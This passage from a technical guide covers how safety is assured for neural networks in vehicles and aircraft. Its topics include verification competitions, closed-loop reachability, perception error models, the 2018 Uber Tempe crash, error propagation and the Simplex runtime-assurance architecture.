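Of the networks in the competition, the traffic sign classifiers are the most similar to the aircraft's sign detector, and they had the worst results. Their developers restricted weights to +1 and −1 so that the networks could run on cheap hardware. The most accurate one classifies 96% of German road signs correctly. The checks tested whether small changes to the pixels of nine test images could change the classification. The tool found such a change in 36 of the 45 checks and could prove nothing in the other nine checks. Nine images are a small sample, but the results show that a high test score did not make these networks robust to small pixel changes.

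Developers can train a network to make proofs easier, but this makes it less accurate. One set of problems in 2026 used classifiers trained this way on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. One of them classifies 84% of the test images correctly, while ordinary networks exceed 95%. The tool could prove that the answer stays correct under changes of up to 2 brightness levels out of 255 for only 66% of the images. For a similar network trained to withstand changes of 8 levels, the figures were 57% and 35%.

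### Can the proof be wrong?

The mathematics behind a proof may be sound while the program that carries it out contains a mistake. False proofs are hard to detect in the competition, because nobody knows the right answer to most of the problems. A proof counts as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample.

The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer cases, 77 more than the winner. ACT may have a better method for those networks or it may have an error, and the scoring cannot distinguish the two. The benchmark's designers had already removed the cases where they could easily find counterexamples, so a false proof there is especially hard to expose. Another benchmark, SoundnessBench, addresses this problem by including networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples.

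Rounding causes a different kind of error. A proof usually treats the network as a function of exact real numbers, but computers round their results, and different processors round differently. In 2025 the organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. Under the rules they adopted for 2026, a counterexample that works only within a tolerance of 0.0001 earns points but doesn't discredit another tool's proof. On a set of 50 cruise-control problems, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, while two other tools each reported 17 counterexamples. At least one problem therefore had both a reported proof and a reported counterexample, and all three tools kept their points.

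An engineer can guard against rounding errors by proving a slightly stricter limit than necessary, for instance that an output stays below 1.4 when the limit is 1.5. The engineer should also verify the version of the network that will run in the vehicle, since developers often reduce the precision of the weights to save memory. To guard against faulty tools, Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to require proofs that a separate program can check. Such proofs would matter even more for tools that people have not written line by line, such as the 2026 runner-up, Vibecheck, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built in two months with an AI coding assistant. None of Vibecheck's results counted as wrong, but a certification authority would need stronger evidence than a good competition score.

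### Controllers in a closed loop

A proof about a single output is not enough for a controller, because each output changes the next input. A steering network may give a reasonable command at every moment and still make the car swing from side to side until it leaves the road. Closed-loop reachability analysis checks the network and vehicle together over time. It starts with all the states in which the vehicle might begin, calculates every command the network could give, and uses a mathematical model of the vehicle to find every state that could come next. It repeats this for each time step and checks that none of these states is unsafe.

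Suppose that a car starts within 1 metre of the centre of its lane, and that someone has proved that its steering network removes between 40% and 60% of the error at each step. The error is then at most 0.6 metres after one step and 0.36 after two. A tool that tracked only ranges would combine an error between −1 and 1 with a correction between −0.6 and 0.6, and calculate that the error could reach 1.6 metres after one step and 2.56 after two. As in the two-input network, the interval method ignores how two quantities are connected, and here the resulting overestimate grows at every step.

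Practical tools therefore describe the states with geometric shapes that preserve such connections. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, uses shapes called star sets, and CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, uses zonotopes. Both can verify a network alone or inside a control loop. ARCH-COMP, an annual competition in verifying computer-controlled physical systems, has had a category for neural controllers since 2019.

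Reachability analysis normally covers a limited period, such as the next ten seconds. A barrier certificate can cover unlimited time. It is a function B of the system's state that meets three conditions:

- B is zero or negative in every state where the system may start.
- B is positive in every unsafe state.
- Wherever B is exactly zero, the system's motion makes it decrease.

To become unsafe, the system would have to cross from negative to positive values of B, and the last condition makes this impossible.

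Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues (2018), in *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems*, describe a way to find such a function automatically. They simulate the system from random starting points and fit a candidate function to the results. A solver then looks for a state where the candidate fails to decrease. If it finds one, they run a new simulation from that state and fit again. Once the solver finds none, they look for a boundary value that separates the starting states from the unsafe ones.

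Tuncali and colleagues applied the method to a car that a neural network steers along a path, and proved that the car never leaves a safe region around the path. The method could handle controllers with a thousand neurons. But the car in the proof moves at constant speed and cannot skid, and its network receives the exact distance and angle from the path. The proof would not hold for a real car on ice, or for one whose camera misjudged the distance. They stress that they had not yet tried the method on real designs.

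### TaxiNet and the missing camera

A camera interrupts the calculations in a closed-loop proof. The tool can compute the aircraft's next position, but it also needs the image the camera will capture there, and no formula derives that image from the position. Research on TaxiNet, a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a runway from camera images, has produced two substitutes for such a formula.

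In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), Sydney Katz and colleagues trained a generative network to produce a runway image from four numbers: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading, and two values that stand for other variations in the scene. They then joined it to the controller network, which takes the image as input. The combined network computes a steering command from the four numbers, so a tool can verify it much as it would verify ACAS Xu.

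The taxiing controller in the competition table comes from this work. Each of its 60 cases tests whether the steering command stays within a set margin of a simple linear formula, which engineers could then use in place of the network when they analyse the whole aircraft. Nine tools solved all 60 cases in 2026.

The proof covers only images the generator can produce. If the training photographs contained no wet runways, the generator probably cannot produce them, and the controller could fail in the rain without contradicting the proof. The competition cases also limit the two extra values to between −0.8 and 0.8, which excludes the more unusual images the generator could produce. To rely on such a proof, a team would need separate evidence that the generator covers the images the camera will capture, and only tests on real images can supply that evidence.

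Corina Păsăreanu and colleagues published the other approach in 2023. They replaced the camera and the network with a table that gives the probability of each estimate for each true position. They measured these probabilities by running the network on labelled images. A program called a probabilistic model checker then calculates the chance that the aircraft leaves the runway. A safety analyst can use this failure probability for the whole system directly, but the result is no longer a guarantee for every input.

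Like Pai's binomial formula, the calculation assumes that successive errors are independent. If a skid mark makes the network misjudge the aircraft's position in one image and is still in view in the next, the true chance of leaving the runway could be much higher than calculated.

### The set that nobody can write down

The main objection to verifying perception is that no one can define the set of inputs that matters. For a pedestrian detector, that set is every image that contains a pedestrian. A precise definition would have to determine, for any grid of pixels, whether a person is in it, so it could replace the network as the detector. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) says the difficulty arises because safety requirements concern objects, their positions and their movements, while the network receives pixels.

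Most proofs about images cover a set that is easy to define: one photograph with a known label, such as "pedestrian", and every image that differs from it by at most a small amount per pixel. A colour photograph of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 brightness values. If each can stay the same or go up or down by one level, the number of images in the set has 5,863 digits. They all look like the same photograph to a person, and the set doesn't include a photograph of the same pedestrian taken a second later.

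Several kinds of reply exist, and each solves part of the problem.

Some researchers vary a physical quantity instead of the pixels. In the MetaRoom competition problems, the camera moves or turns slightly in an indoor scene, and the tool must prove that the network still recognises the object. In 2026 α,β-CROWN solved 99 of the 100 cases. But the movements are tiny, for instance a hundredth of a millimetre in either direction. A contractor remounting a camera could easily shift it by more than a centimetre, and covering even one centimetre along a single line would take 500 such proofs for each scene.

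Generative models offer larger and more realistic variation, as with TaxiNet. With a generative model, engineers don't have to define what a pedestrian looks like, but they do have to assume that the model draws pedestrians properly. This is some improvement, since people can inspect the generated images, but the assumption is still unproved.

Another reply is to prove properties that do not require a definition of the object. One competition entry from Collins Aerospace predicts how much longer an aircraft part will last. An engineer can require the prediction to move in the right direction when certain sensor readings get worse, without knowing the correct lifetime. Such checks work best when the inputs are measurements, but their results can be hard to interpret. In 2026 the tools found counterexamples to all 50 properties in a new set that tests whether ACAS Xu networks respond consistently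 in one direction. The networks may be at fault, or there may have been no good reason to expect that behaviour.

Zheng and colleagues propose avoiding the problem through system design. Perception would deliver an explicit description of the scene, with objects, positions and uncertainties, so that engineers could state and prove requirements on everything that uses it. A contract would set out what perception must deliver and under which conditions, though engineers would still rely largely on tests to check that perception meets it. Xiang and colleagues had concluded in 2018 that verifying every part of an autonomous system was unrealistic, and compared it to proving every desirable behaviour of a processor with billions of transistors. They favoured safe system designs and checks during operation.

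The objection therefore holds for the claim that people most want to prove, that a detector finds every pedestrian or every sign, but it is weak against proofs about controllers and other components with measurable inputs. For perception, a team can still use proofs about small changes to cover sensor noise, and combine them with tests that sample the variety of real scenes. Suppose the developers of the sign detector draw 26,393 independent images, as in Pai's calculation. An image passes only if the detector finds the sign and a tool proves that it would still find it after any sensor noise up to a stated size. If at most 10% of the images fail, the true miss probability is at most 11.2%, with 99.9% confidence, even if the noise in each image is the worst possible within that limit. The CIFAR-10 results suggest that few current networks would pass such a test.

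### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers also look inside networks to explain how they work. They might map the pixels that most influenced an answer, or identify a hidden unit that activates when an image contains red circles. This can reveal a problem that an accuracy figure doesn't show. If a map suggests that the sign detector relies on the grass beside the sign, engineers know to test it at an airport where signs stand on concrete.

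An explanation of this kind proves nothing by itself. It normally describes the network's behaviour on the images examined, and other images may activate different units. It may also be misleading. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues showed that some popular methods produce much the same map when a network's trained weights are replaced with random ones, which means the map reflects the image more than anything the network has learned.

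A proof about a network's behavior need not explain how the network works. A tool can prove that an ACAS Xu network never gives certain advice, and the engineers may still have no idea how the network arrives at its scores. A safety argument can use interpretability to decide what to test or which property to prove, but it should rest its claims on the results of the test or proof.

### Choosing between black-box and white-box work

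Sampling can be mistaken for proof. SobolBox, a tool in both competitions, treats the network as a black box. It runs the network on well-spread inputs, searches near the extremes, and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer acknowledges that these reports are not proofs. In 2025 it reported 1,122 properties as true, but 382 of those reports turned out to be wrong when the organisers accepted counterexamples within a tolerance of one millionth. No other tool lost more than 19 results to the same change.

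A sensible plan for the aircraft braking system would use both kinds of work. The confirmation rule has only 4,096 possible patterns of twelve results, so engineers can check all of them. They can analyse the braking controller in a closed loop, because its inputs are measurements. They can only estimate how often the detector misses a real sign, by testing it on whole approaches, but they can prove that small amounts of camera noise don't change its answers.

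| | Black-box testing | White-box verification |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Permission to run the component, or a simulator of the system | The weights and structure of the exact version in service |
| Claim obtained | An example of failure, or a limit on the failure probability at a stated confidence | A guarantee for every input in a stated set, or a counterexample |
| Scale | Networks of any size, but very rare failures need too many runs | Wide input sets for small networks with few inputs; mostly tiny changes for large image networks |
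| Dependence on a specification | A way to recognise failure in each run, and for probabilities a model of service conditions | A formal definition of both the input set and the property |
| Typical misuse | Treating a search that found no failure as proof that none exists | Presenting a proof about small pixel changes as proof that the detector finds real signs |

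## Tracing sensor and perception errors to the decision

A perception error is the difference between the true scene and the description that perception passes to the planner. It causes harm only if it changes what the vehicle does. A vehicle can misplace a tree by a metre and still drive safely, but the same error about a car in the next lane may cause a collision. An analyst therefore has to find out which perception errors lead to a wrong decision, and how often.

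Most self-driving systems process a detection in two steps before planning. Tracking links detections of the same object in successive images and estimates its speed. Prediction estimates where the object will move over the next few seconds. Each step can correct a detection error, pass it on or make it worse.

### Six kinds of error

| Error | Effect on tracking | Effect on prediction and planning |
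|---|---|---|
| Missed object | The tracker bridges a short gap by assuming steady motion, but drops the object after a long one | The planner treats the way as clear |
| False object | The tracker usually discards a single false detection, but may accept several in a row as an object | The vehicle brakes or swerves for nothing |
| Wrong class | The tracker may treat the object as new and lose its speed | Prediction expects the wrong movement, for instance a cyclist who stays still like a post |
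| Noise | Scatter in position becomes a larger scatter in speed | Predicted paths jump about, and the vehicle may brake and release repeatedly |
| Bias | A constant offset cancels out of the speed but stays in the position | The vehicle consistently stops too late or too early |
| Delay | The track describes where the object used to be | The vehicle reacts late, however accurate the detection was |

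Noise in sensor measurements can cause larger errors in later steps. If each measured position is typically wrong by half a metre, and the tracker calculates speed from two positions a tenth of a second apart, the speed will typically be wrong by about 7 metres per second. Comparing positions a full second apart cuts the error to 0.7 metres per second, but the tracker then takes longer to detect sudden braking. Even the smaller error makes the predicted position wrong by about 2 metres after three seconds, which is more than half the width of a lane.

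*SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on vehicle sensors, gives general rules for how errors move between these steps. Accidental errors can follow the same routes as deliberate ones. Tracking can make a false object persist even if it appears in only some frames. Combining several sensors can suppress an error, unless the faulty sensor dominates the result.

Prediction can make an error about a distant object affect the car's immediate decision. In one of the survey's examples, an attacker makes a car's lidar detect a vehicle that isn't there. A false vehicle within five metres would trigger emergency braking directly, but modern sensors make it difficult to create one that close. A moving false vehicle at medium range is easier to create, and the car may brake hard because it predicts that their paths will cross. These rules help an analyst find ways an error could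 lead to a hazard, but they don't give probabilities.

### The braking system's margin

In the aircraft emergency braking system, time determines whether an error matters. The stopping distance worked out earlier depends on the speed v, the pilot's reaction time t and the deceleration a:

v · t + v² / (2a) = 15.43 × 3 + 15.43² / (2 × 6) = 46.3 + 19.8 = 66.1 metres.

That leaves 18.9 of the 85 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detection. Each further tenth of a second uses another 1.5 metres. Fitting twelve images into 1.2 seconds requires about ten images a second and leaves almost no time to spare.

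The table shows the effect of losing part of that margin. It assumes ten images a second, an independent 0.1 probability of missing the sign in each image, and a component that confirms the sign on the sixth detection. The speeds, distances and times come from Pai, and the other values are calculated from these figures and the assumptions.

| Change | Distance left for detection | Images in time | Probability of no confirmation in time |
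|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 m | 12 | 0.00005 |
| 0.1 s of extra processing delay | 17.3 m | 11 | 0.0003 |
| 0.2 s of extra processing delay | 15.8 m | 10 | 0.0016 |
| Distance overestimated by 10% | 11.1 m | 7 | 0.15 |
| Pilot reacts in 3.5 s instead of 3 s | 11.2 m | 7 | 0.15 |
| Deceleration of 3 m/s² on a slippery surface | None | 0 | 1 |

A delay of one tenth of a second is enough to exceed the detector's budget of 2 × 10⁻⁴, even though the network still gets 90% of images right. On the slippery surface, the aircraft needs 86 metres to stop, so even a perfect detector would confirm the sign too late.

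Pai's system doesn't estimate distance, so the distance row assumes a variant that does, and that starts counting detections when a sign appears to be 85 metres away. With a 10% overestimate, the sign is really 77 metres away by then. Such an error could easily arise if the system judges distance from the width of the sign in the image. If the sign should be 11 pixels wide at 77 metres and the system measures 10, it will place the sign at 85 metres, and this one-pixel error will leave the crew with half a second less time.

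### Changing classifications in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel. In its 2019 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed what the system had detected and decided. Radar first picked up Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 110 metres away and travelling at 44 mph. The system tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian.

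| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other object | Stationary, outside the car's path | None |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other object | Stationary, or travelling along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Stationary, then travelling along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other object | Stationary, partly in the car's path | Plan to steer around her |
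| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | One-second wait before any braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Warning sound and gradual slowing |

Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. Without that history, it could not calculate the pedestrian's speed, so it treated her as stationary. When a classification lasted long enough to build up a new history, the software predicted that an object classified as a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would continue along that lane. The design did not account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. Uber later changed the software to keep earlier positions when the classification changes.

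Uber had introduced the one-second wait because false alarms could make the car brake hard unnecessarily. When the wait began, the car was about 23 metres from Herzberg. Immediate braking at 7 m/s² could not have stopped it in time, but would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to roughly 17 mph.

The changing classifications explain why the car didn't brake earlier, but the operator, who was there as a safeguard, was looking at her phone. The board gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment among the contributing factors.

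### Why accuracy scores weigh errors wrongly

A metric that only measures whether the system detected an object would have counted much of the Tempe sequence as a success. A metric that also checks the object's class would have recorded errors, but would not have distinguished a constant misclassification from an alternating one. If the system had classified Herzberg as a bicycle throughout, it would at least have kept a history of her movement.

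Position scores have a similar weakness. Developers commonly take the box a detector draws around an object and the true box, and divide the area they share by the total area they cover. If a detector places a car 4.5 metres long one metre too far forward, the score is 3.5/5.5, or 0.64. Placing it one metre too far back gives the same score. But the first error leaves a vehicle following behind with a metre less braking distance than it expects, while the second leaves it with a metre more.

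A task-relevant metric instead measures how much an error changes the decision. In 2020, Jonah Philion, Amlan Kar and Sanja Fidler proposed running a planner twice on the same scene, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones. The planner gives a probability for each place the vehicle might go next, and the metric measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ. It can therefore separate harmless missed detections from dangerous ones, even though both lower recall by the same amount.

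This metric depends on the planner as much as on the detector. If the planner wrongly ignores some objects, the metric will make missing them look harmless. Uber's software was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, so a correct label might have changed its prediction too little for the metric to reveal the danger. A team can reduce this problem by comparing the chosen action with what a safe driver would have done, but someone then has to define safe driving for each scene.

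### Perception error models

To estimate how often errors lead to a bad decision, a team could simulate every camera image, but this is slow. A perception error model replaces the camera and the network with a statistical description of their mistakes:

perceived scene = true scene + ε,

where ε is the error. The team needs recordings in which it knows both the true scene and what perception reported. It fits a probability distribution to the differences, then runs the planner in a simple simulator that adds random errors from that distribution. The output is an estimate of how often the vehicle fails. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, cite an earlier study that used such models to estimate failure probabilities for an emergency braking system. That study argued that photorealistic simulation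 may be unnecessary if the model reproduces the main features and probabilities of the errors.

Engineers can also analyse the model mathematically. In *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) model three kinds of error: random noise, a bias within a known limit, and sudden switches such as losing sight of an object. They describe the switches as a Markov chain, a process in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. They derive a condition under which the vehicle's average squared deviation from its target stays bounded.

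A simplified, invented example shows what the condition tests. Suppose a car is following another and halves the error in its distance at each step when it detects the car ahead. When it misses the car ahead, the error grows by 20%. If 10% of detections fail independently, the squared error changes on average by a factor of

0.9 × 0.5² + 0.1 × 1.2² = 0.37

at each step, so errors die away. Now suppose that 10% still fail overall, but that after one miss the next detection fails with probability 0.7. During a run of misses, the squared error grows by a factor of 1.44 at each step, and the run continues with probability 0.7. Multiplying these gives 1.008, which is more than 1, so the average squared error grows without limit. The average run is only 3.3 images long, but the rare long runs produce enormous errors.

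A bound on the average error is weaker than a safety guarantee. If the typical (root-mean-square) error is 1 metre and the car has 10 metres to spare, this shows only that the chance of exceeding the margin at a given moment is at most 1%. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis also relies on a simplified description of traffic. Any gap in the recordings, such as a lack of data from low sun, affects both the simulated and the mathematical versions.

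### From confusion matrices to Markov chains

Many development teams already have a confusion matrix, a table of how often a classifier gives each answer for each true class. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021) describes how to use this table to calculate the probability that a whole system meets a requirement. The calculation also uses the controller, the vehicle's starting state, the true state of its surroundings, and the requirement written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, such as "the car never enters the crossing while a pedestrian is on it".

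The calculation proceeds in four steps:

1. Fix the true scene, for example a pedestrian on the crossing.
2. For each state of the car, use the confusion matrix to find the probability of each perception result.
3. Work out what the controller does with each result and which state the car reaches. These probabilities form a Markov chain.
4. Use a probabilistic model checker, as in the TaxiNet work, to calculate the probability that the chain meets the requirement.

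A hypothetical car has three chances to detect a pedestrian before it reaches a crossing. It starts at speed level 2 and must reach level 0, where it stays. Each detection lowers the speed by one level, and each miss raises it by one, up to level 2. The detector is right 90% of the time.

The car stops if its first two results are detections (probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81), or if it misses first and then detects twice (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081). The total is 0.891. If it detects, misses and detects again, it has also made two detections but is still moving. An analyst who counted any two detections out of three as a stop would calculate 0.972. The true chance of failing to stop is 10.9%, about four times the 2.8% from the simple count.

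Existing model checkers have handled chains with billions of states, so computing power is rarely the first obstacle. The method assumes that the surroundings don't change and that successive results are independent once the true scene is known. The second assumption fails for the correlated misses discussed earlier. An ordinary confusion matrix also combines near and distant objects. Apurva Badithela and colleagues addressed this in 2022 by using separate matrices for different distances and categories based on the information the planner needs. In their car and pedestrian example, these matrices gave less pessimistic results than ordinary ones.

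If a team knows how often each true scene occurs, it can weight the results and calculate a probability for the whole operational design domain.

### Perception contracts and error limits

Perception contracts can specify the largest error allowed in each situation. Engineers then prove that the controller keeps the vehicle safe as long as perception meets the contract.

Suppose that a car is x metres from the centre of its lane and that perception reports x + e, where e is the error. At each step, the steering corrects half of the reported distance, so the car's next position is

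x − ½(x + e) = ½x − ½e.

The car in the earlier lane-centring example had 0.95 metres to spare on each side. If x and e are both no larger than 0.95 metres in either direction, the next position is at most 0.475 + 0.475 = 0.95 metres from the centre. The same argument applies at every later step, so the car never leaves its lane.

A contract can also set different limits for errors in different directions, which a requirement on average position error would not do. When the car is at the left edge of its safe range, perception can overestimate the distance from the centre by up to 2.85 metres, because this only makes the car steer back harder. If perception underestimates the distance by more than 0.95 metres, the car leaves the lane.

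In 2022, Chiao Hsieh, Sayan Mitra and colleagues at the University of Illinois published a method that constructs such limits from sample images, the safety requirement and an analysis of the control software. They applied it to a lane-following vehicle and a farm robot, and used software verification tools to prove that each system was safe when perception stayed within the limits. The proofs don't cover any perception results outside the limits. The researchers couldn't prove that the networks always stayed within them, so they measured the proportion of test results that did, which they called precision.

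In 2020, Sarah Dean and colleagues tried to derive a limit on the perception error at untested positions from the errors at tested ones. For example, if the error is at most 0.3 metres at every tested position and changes by at most 0.2 metres per metre travelled, then it is at most 0.35 metres at a point 0.25 metres from a tested one. They proved that a controller designed around such a limit is safe when the vehicle's dynamics are linear and known. The method needs many tested positions and assumes the image depends smoothly on the vehicle's position. Glare can break that assumption by changing the image completely while the vehicle stays in the same place.

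Conformal prediction provides a limit on perception error without assuming any particular distribution of errors. An engineer collects 999 errors from representative conditions, sorts them by size and takes the 990th smallest as the limit. If the next image comes from the same conditions, the probability that its error exceeds the limit is at most 1%. In 2023, Shuo Yang and colleagues combined such limits with a controller that allows for them, and demonstrated the method for a one-tenth-scale car with lidar.

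The 1% chance of exceeding the error limit applies to each estimate separately. Over 100 estimates, the chance that at least one error exceeds the limit can be as high as 100%, so there is no guarantee for the whole journey. A team can instead calibrate on complete journeys, using the largest error in each, but then it needs 999 journeys rather than 999 images. The controller may also take the vehicle to places where the calibration images no longer represent what the camera records.

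### Errors that raise the rate of later errors

*A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models when errors occur, whereas the methods so far describe what happens at each moment. It distinguishes a primary error, which a module makes by itself, from a propagated error, which an earlier module triggers. For example, a locating module may misplace a car because the camera module has just missed it.

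In the version that they use for numerical tests, the error rate of a later module at time t is

λ(t) = λ₀ + Σ αβ · exp(−β(t − tⱼ)), summed over all earlier upstream errors at times tⱼ.

Here λ₀ is the module's own constant error rate, α is the average number of later errors that one upstream error causes, and β determines how quickly that error's influence fades as new sensor data correct or replace the old.

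In one of their tests, two upstream modules each make 0.2 errors per unit of time, λ₀ is 0.5, and α and β are both 0.3. The later module then averages 0.5 + 2 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62 errors per unit of time. About a fifth of these errors come from upstream, so perfecting both upstream modules would still leave the other four fifths. An upstream error's influence halves in 2.3 units of time. Engineers can use such figures to decide which module to improve.

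Recorded errors are not labeled as primary or propagated, so the method estimates this from their timing. It takes the error times in each module as input and predicts how many errors will follow. Pan and colleagues generated errors by corrupting camera and lidar data in a driving simulator, at rates based on published results for snow, rain and fog. They fitted the model to the first 180 seconds of each run and predicted the number of errors in the last 20 seconds.

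The model was about as accurate as three standard reliability models when bad weather lasted for the whole run, and clearly more accurate when bad weather came and went. The standard models don't use upstream errors, so a comparison with another model that does would be a stronger test.

The model assumes that errors at each stage come only from the stage immediately before it, and that parallel modules err independently of each other in given weather. Pan and colleagues have not yet tested it on real driving data. It also predicts only the number of errors, not which ones matter, so an analyst would need another method to connect that number to a collision.

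### A model in which driving policy dominated

*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) connects errors to accidents by including road hazards in the model. An accident in this model requires both a hazard, such as a car braking ahead, and a wrong response. The response can be wrong because perception misses the hazard or because the driving policy (the planner and its safety monitors) reacts badly.

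The model has eight states, defined by whether the car is at an intersection, is travelling faster than 15 metres per second, and has to brake. Popov and colleagues used recordings of human drivers to estimate how often cars move between these states. They had no comparable data for some failure rates, so they chose ranges of values and compared the results over 9,100 hours of driving.

| What can fail | Assumed failure rate | Probability of a serious accident | Probability of a minor accident |
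|---|---|---|---|
| Perception only | Overlooks 1 hazard in 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.0012 |
| Driving policy only | 10⁻⁵ | 0.012 | Just over 0.02 |

When both detection and the policy could fail, the results depended almost entirely on how often the policy failed after a correct and timely detection. Popov and colleagues made the policy up to 1,000 times more likely to fail after a late detection, but the results changed little because late detections were so rare.

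The table doesn't establish that planners are more dangerous than detectors in real cars. It compares a probability per hazard with a failure rate over time, and neither figure was measured on an actual system. Popov and colleagues describe the difference between the worst cases as two orders of magnitude, but 0.012 is only 12 times 0.001. They also consider the perception performance they assumed very optimistic compared with image classification results.

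The perception case further assumes that the car eventually notices every hazard and cannot crash before noticing it. In the recordings, a car driving freely at speed started braking at a rate of about 170 times an hour. Even at 100 hazards an hour, perception would overlook about 910 in 9,100 hours. In the model, the probability that these lead to an accident of either kind is about 0.002, so at most two or three overlooked hazards in a million end in a crash, which is partly why perception matters little in this model.

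The model is more useful for comparing driving conditions. When perception was equally likely to fail in every condition, failures at high speed on open stretches contributed most to serious accidents, followed by failures at high speed in intersections. At low speed, failures in intersections contributed more than those on open stretches. After repeating the analysis with data from the roads where its cars will drive, a developer could use the ranking to decide where to improve perception first.

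### Why errors don't simply add up

Engineers often combine independent errors by adding their squares and taking the square root. Typical errors of 3 and 4 centimetres then give a typical total of 5 centimetres, because the errors sometimes partly cancel. If one cause, such as a knocked camera mount, produces both errors in the same direction, they add up to 7 centimetres.

One error can also make a system more sensitive to another. In *System-Level Error Propagation and Tail-Risk Amplification in Reference-Based Robotic Navigation*, Hu, Li and Cao (2026) studied a surgical-style robot that finds its target using two X-ray views and a reference frame attached to its arm. They simulated frames rotated up to two degrees out of alignment and added noise to the image positions. When the frame was misaligned, the same noise caused much larger errors among the worst 5% of results, because the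 misalignment distorted the geometry the robot used to interpret every later measurement. Shifting the frame without rotating it had little effect.

Hu and colleagues found the same trend in bench tests with a real X-ray machine and three levels of misalignment. They could not separate rotation from shifting in those tests, so the evidence that rotation is the main cause comes from simulation. Measuring misalignment and noise separately, then adding the results, would have underestimated the worst errors.

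Feedback has a similar effect in a moving vehicle. Take the car that corrects half of its reported distance from the lane centre, and suppose that perception is wrong by up to 0.2 metres when the car is centred. Away from the centre, the camera views the markings from a less familiar angle, so the possible error increases by g metres for every metre of displacement. In the worst case, the car settles at

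0.2 / (1 − g) metres from the centre.

If g is 0.5, the car settles 0.4 metres from the centre. If g is 0.8, it settles 1 metre away, outside its safe range. If g is 1 or more, the displacement grows without limit. A test on recordings of well-centred driving would give the same 0.2 metres in all these cases, because the detector's mistakes cannot move the car in a recording.

When any one of several failures is enough to cause a hazard, the sum of their probabilities is a safe upper limit on the hazard's probability, provided that each figure reflects real operation. When a hazard requires two safeguards to fail together, engineers often multiply the probabilities, but the result can be far too low if the failures share a cause. Suppose the sign detector and the pilot each miss 1% of signs. If their misses are independent, both miss the same sign once in 10,000 approaches. But the pilot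 and the camera face the same way, so low sun can affect both. If half of each one's misses happen in the 2% of approaches with low sun, both miss the sign about once in 800 approaches.

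## Reducing what the safety claim asks of the network

When engineers cannot show that a network fails rarely enough, they can change the system so that its safety depends less on the network. Usually they add a simpler mechanism that takes over when the network's commands become dangerous. They can then accept a higher failure rate from the network, but the safety analysis has to cover the new mechanism and any cause that could make both fail.

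### The Simplex arrangement

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture. Engineers first used it to try out complex new controllers on safety-critical machines, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). With a learned controller, it works like this:

1. The learned controller proposes a command, such as a steering angle or an acceleration.
2. A runtime monitor, a separate mechanism that checks operation as it happens, measures the state of the vehicle and its surroundings.
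3. A switching rule determines whether a backup controller could still keep the vehicle safe after that command.
4. If it could, the command goes through. If not, the backup controller takes over.
5. The backup, typically a simple program that brakes or holds a safe course, stays in control until a stated release condition holds.

In a variant called shielding, the mechanism blocks or adjusts single commands and leaves the learned controller in charge.

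F-16 fighters carry a system of this type, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), although their main controller is a human. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how it saved a student pilot who lost consciousness during a hard turn in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

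| Part | What the team must show |
|---|---|
| Learned controller | Its commands cannot bypass the switch, and it does not trigger the backup too often |
| Runtime monitor | Its measurements are accurate and prompt enough, including when the network is failing |
| Switching rule | It switches while the backup can still prevent harm |
| Backup controller | It keeps the system safe from every state in which it may take over |

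The safety claim no longer requires the learned controller to give correct commands. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds whatever the main controller does, so developers can replace the network without repeating the proof. They still want some confidence in the main controller, because the arrangement is meant to supplement that confidence, not replace it.

Sometimes the backup is also hard to verify. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replace the advance proof of the backup controller with checks during operation, so even the backup can be a neural network. In one of their case studies, networks provably prevented collisions in groups of F-16s, despite occasionally giving unsafe commands.

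All of this depends on the monitor having accurate information about the situation. A radar can measure the distance to an obstacle without a neural network, but it cannot read a no-entry sign. In the aircraft emergency braking system, the pilot is the main controller and the learned sign detector acts as the monitor, so Simplex does not relax the requirement on the detector. To relax it, the designers would need another way to find the signs, such as comparing the aircraft's satellite position with an airport map. Low sun would not affect that method, but the map would have to be up to date.

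### How late the switch may come

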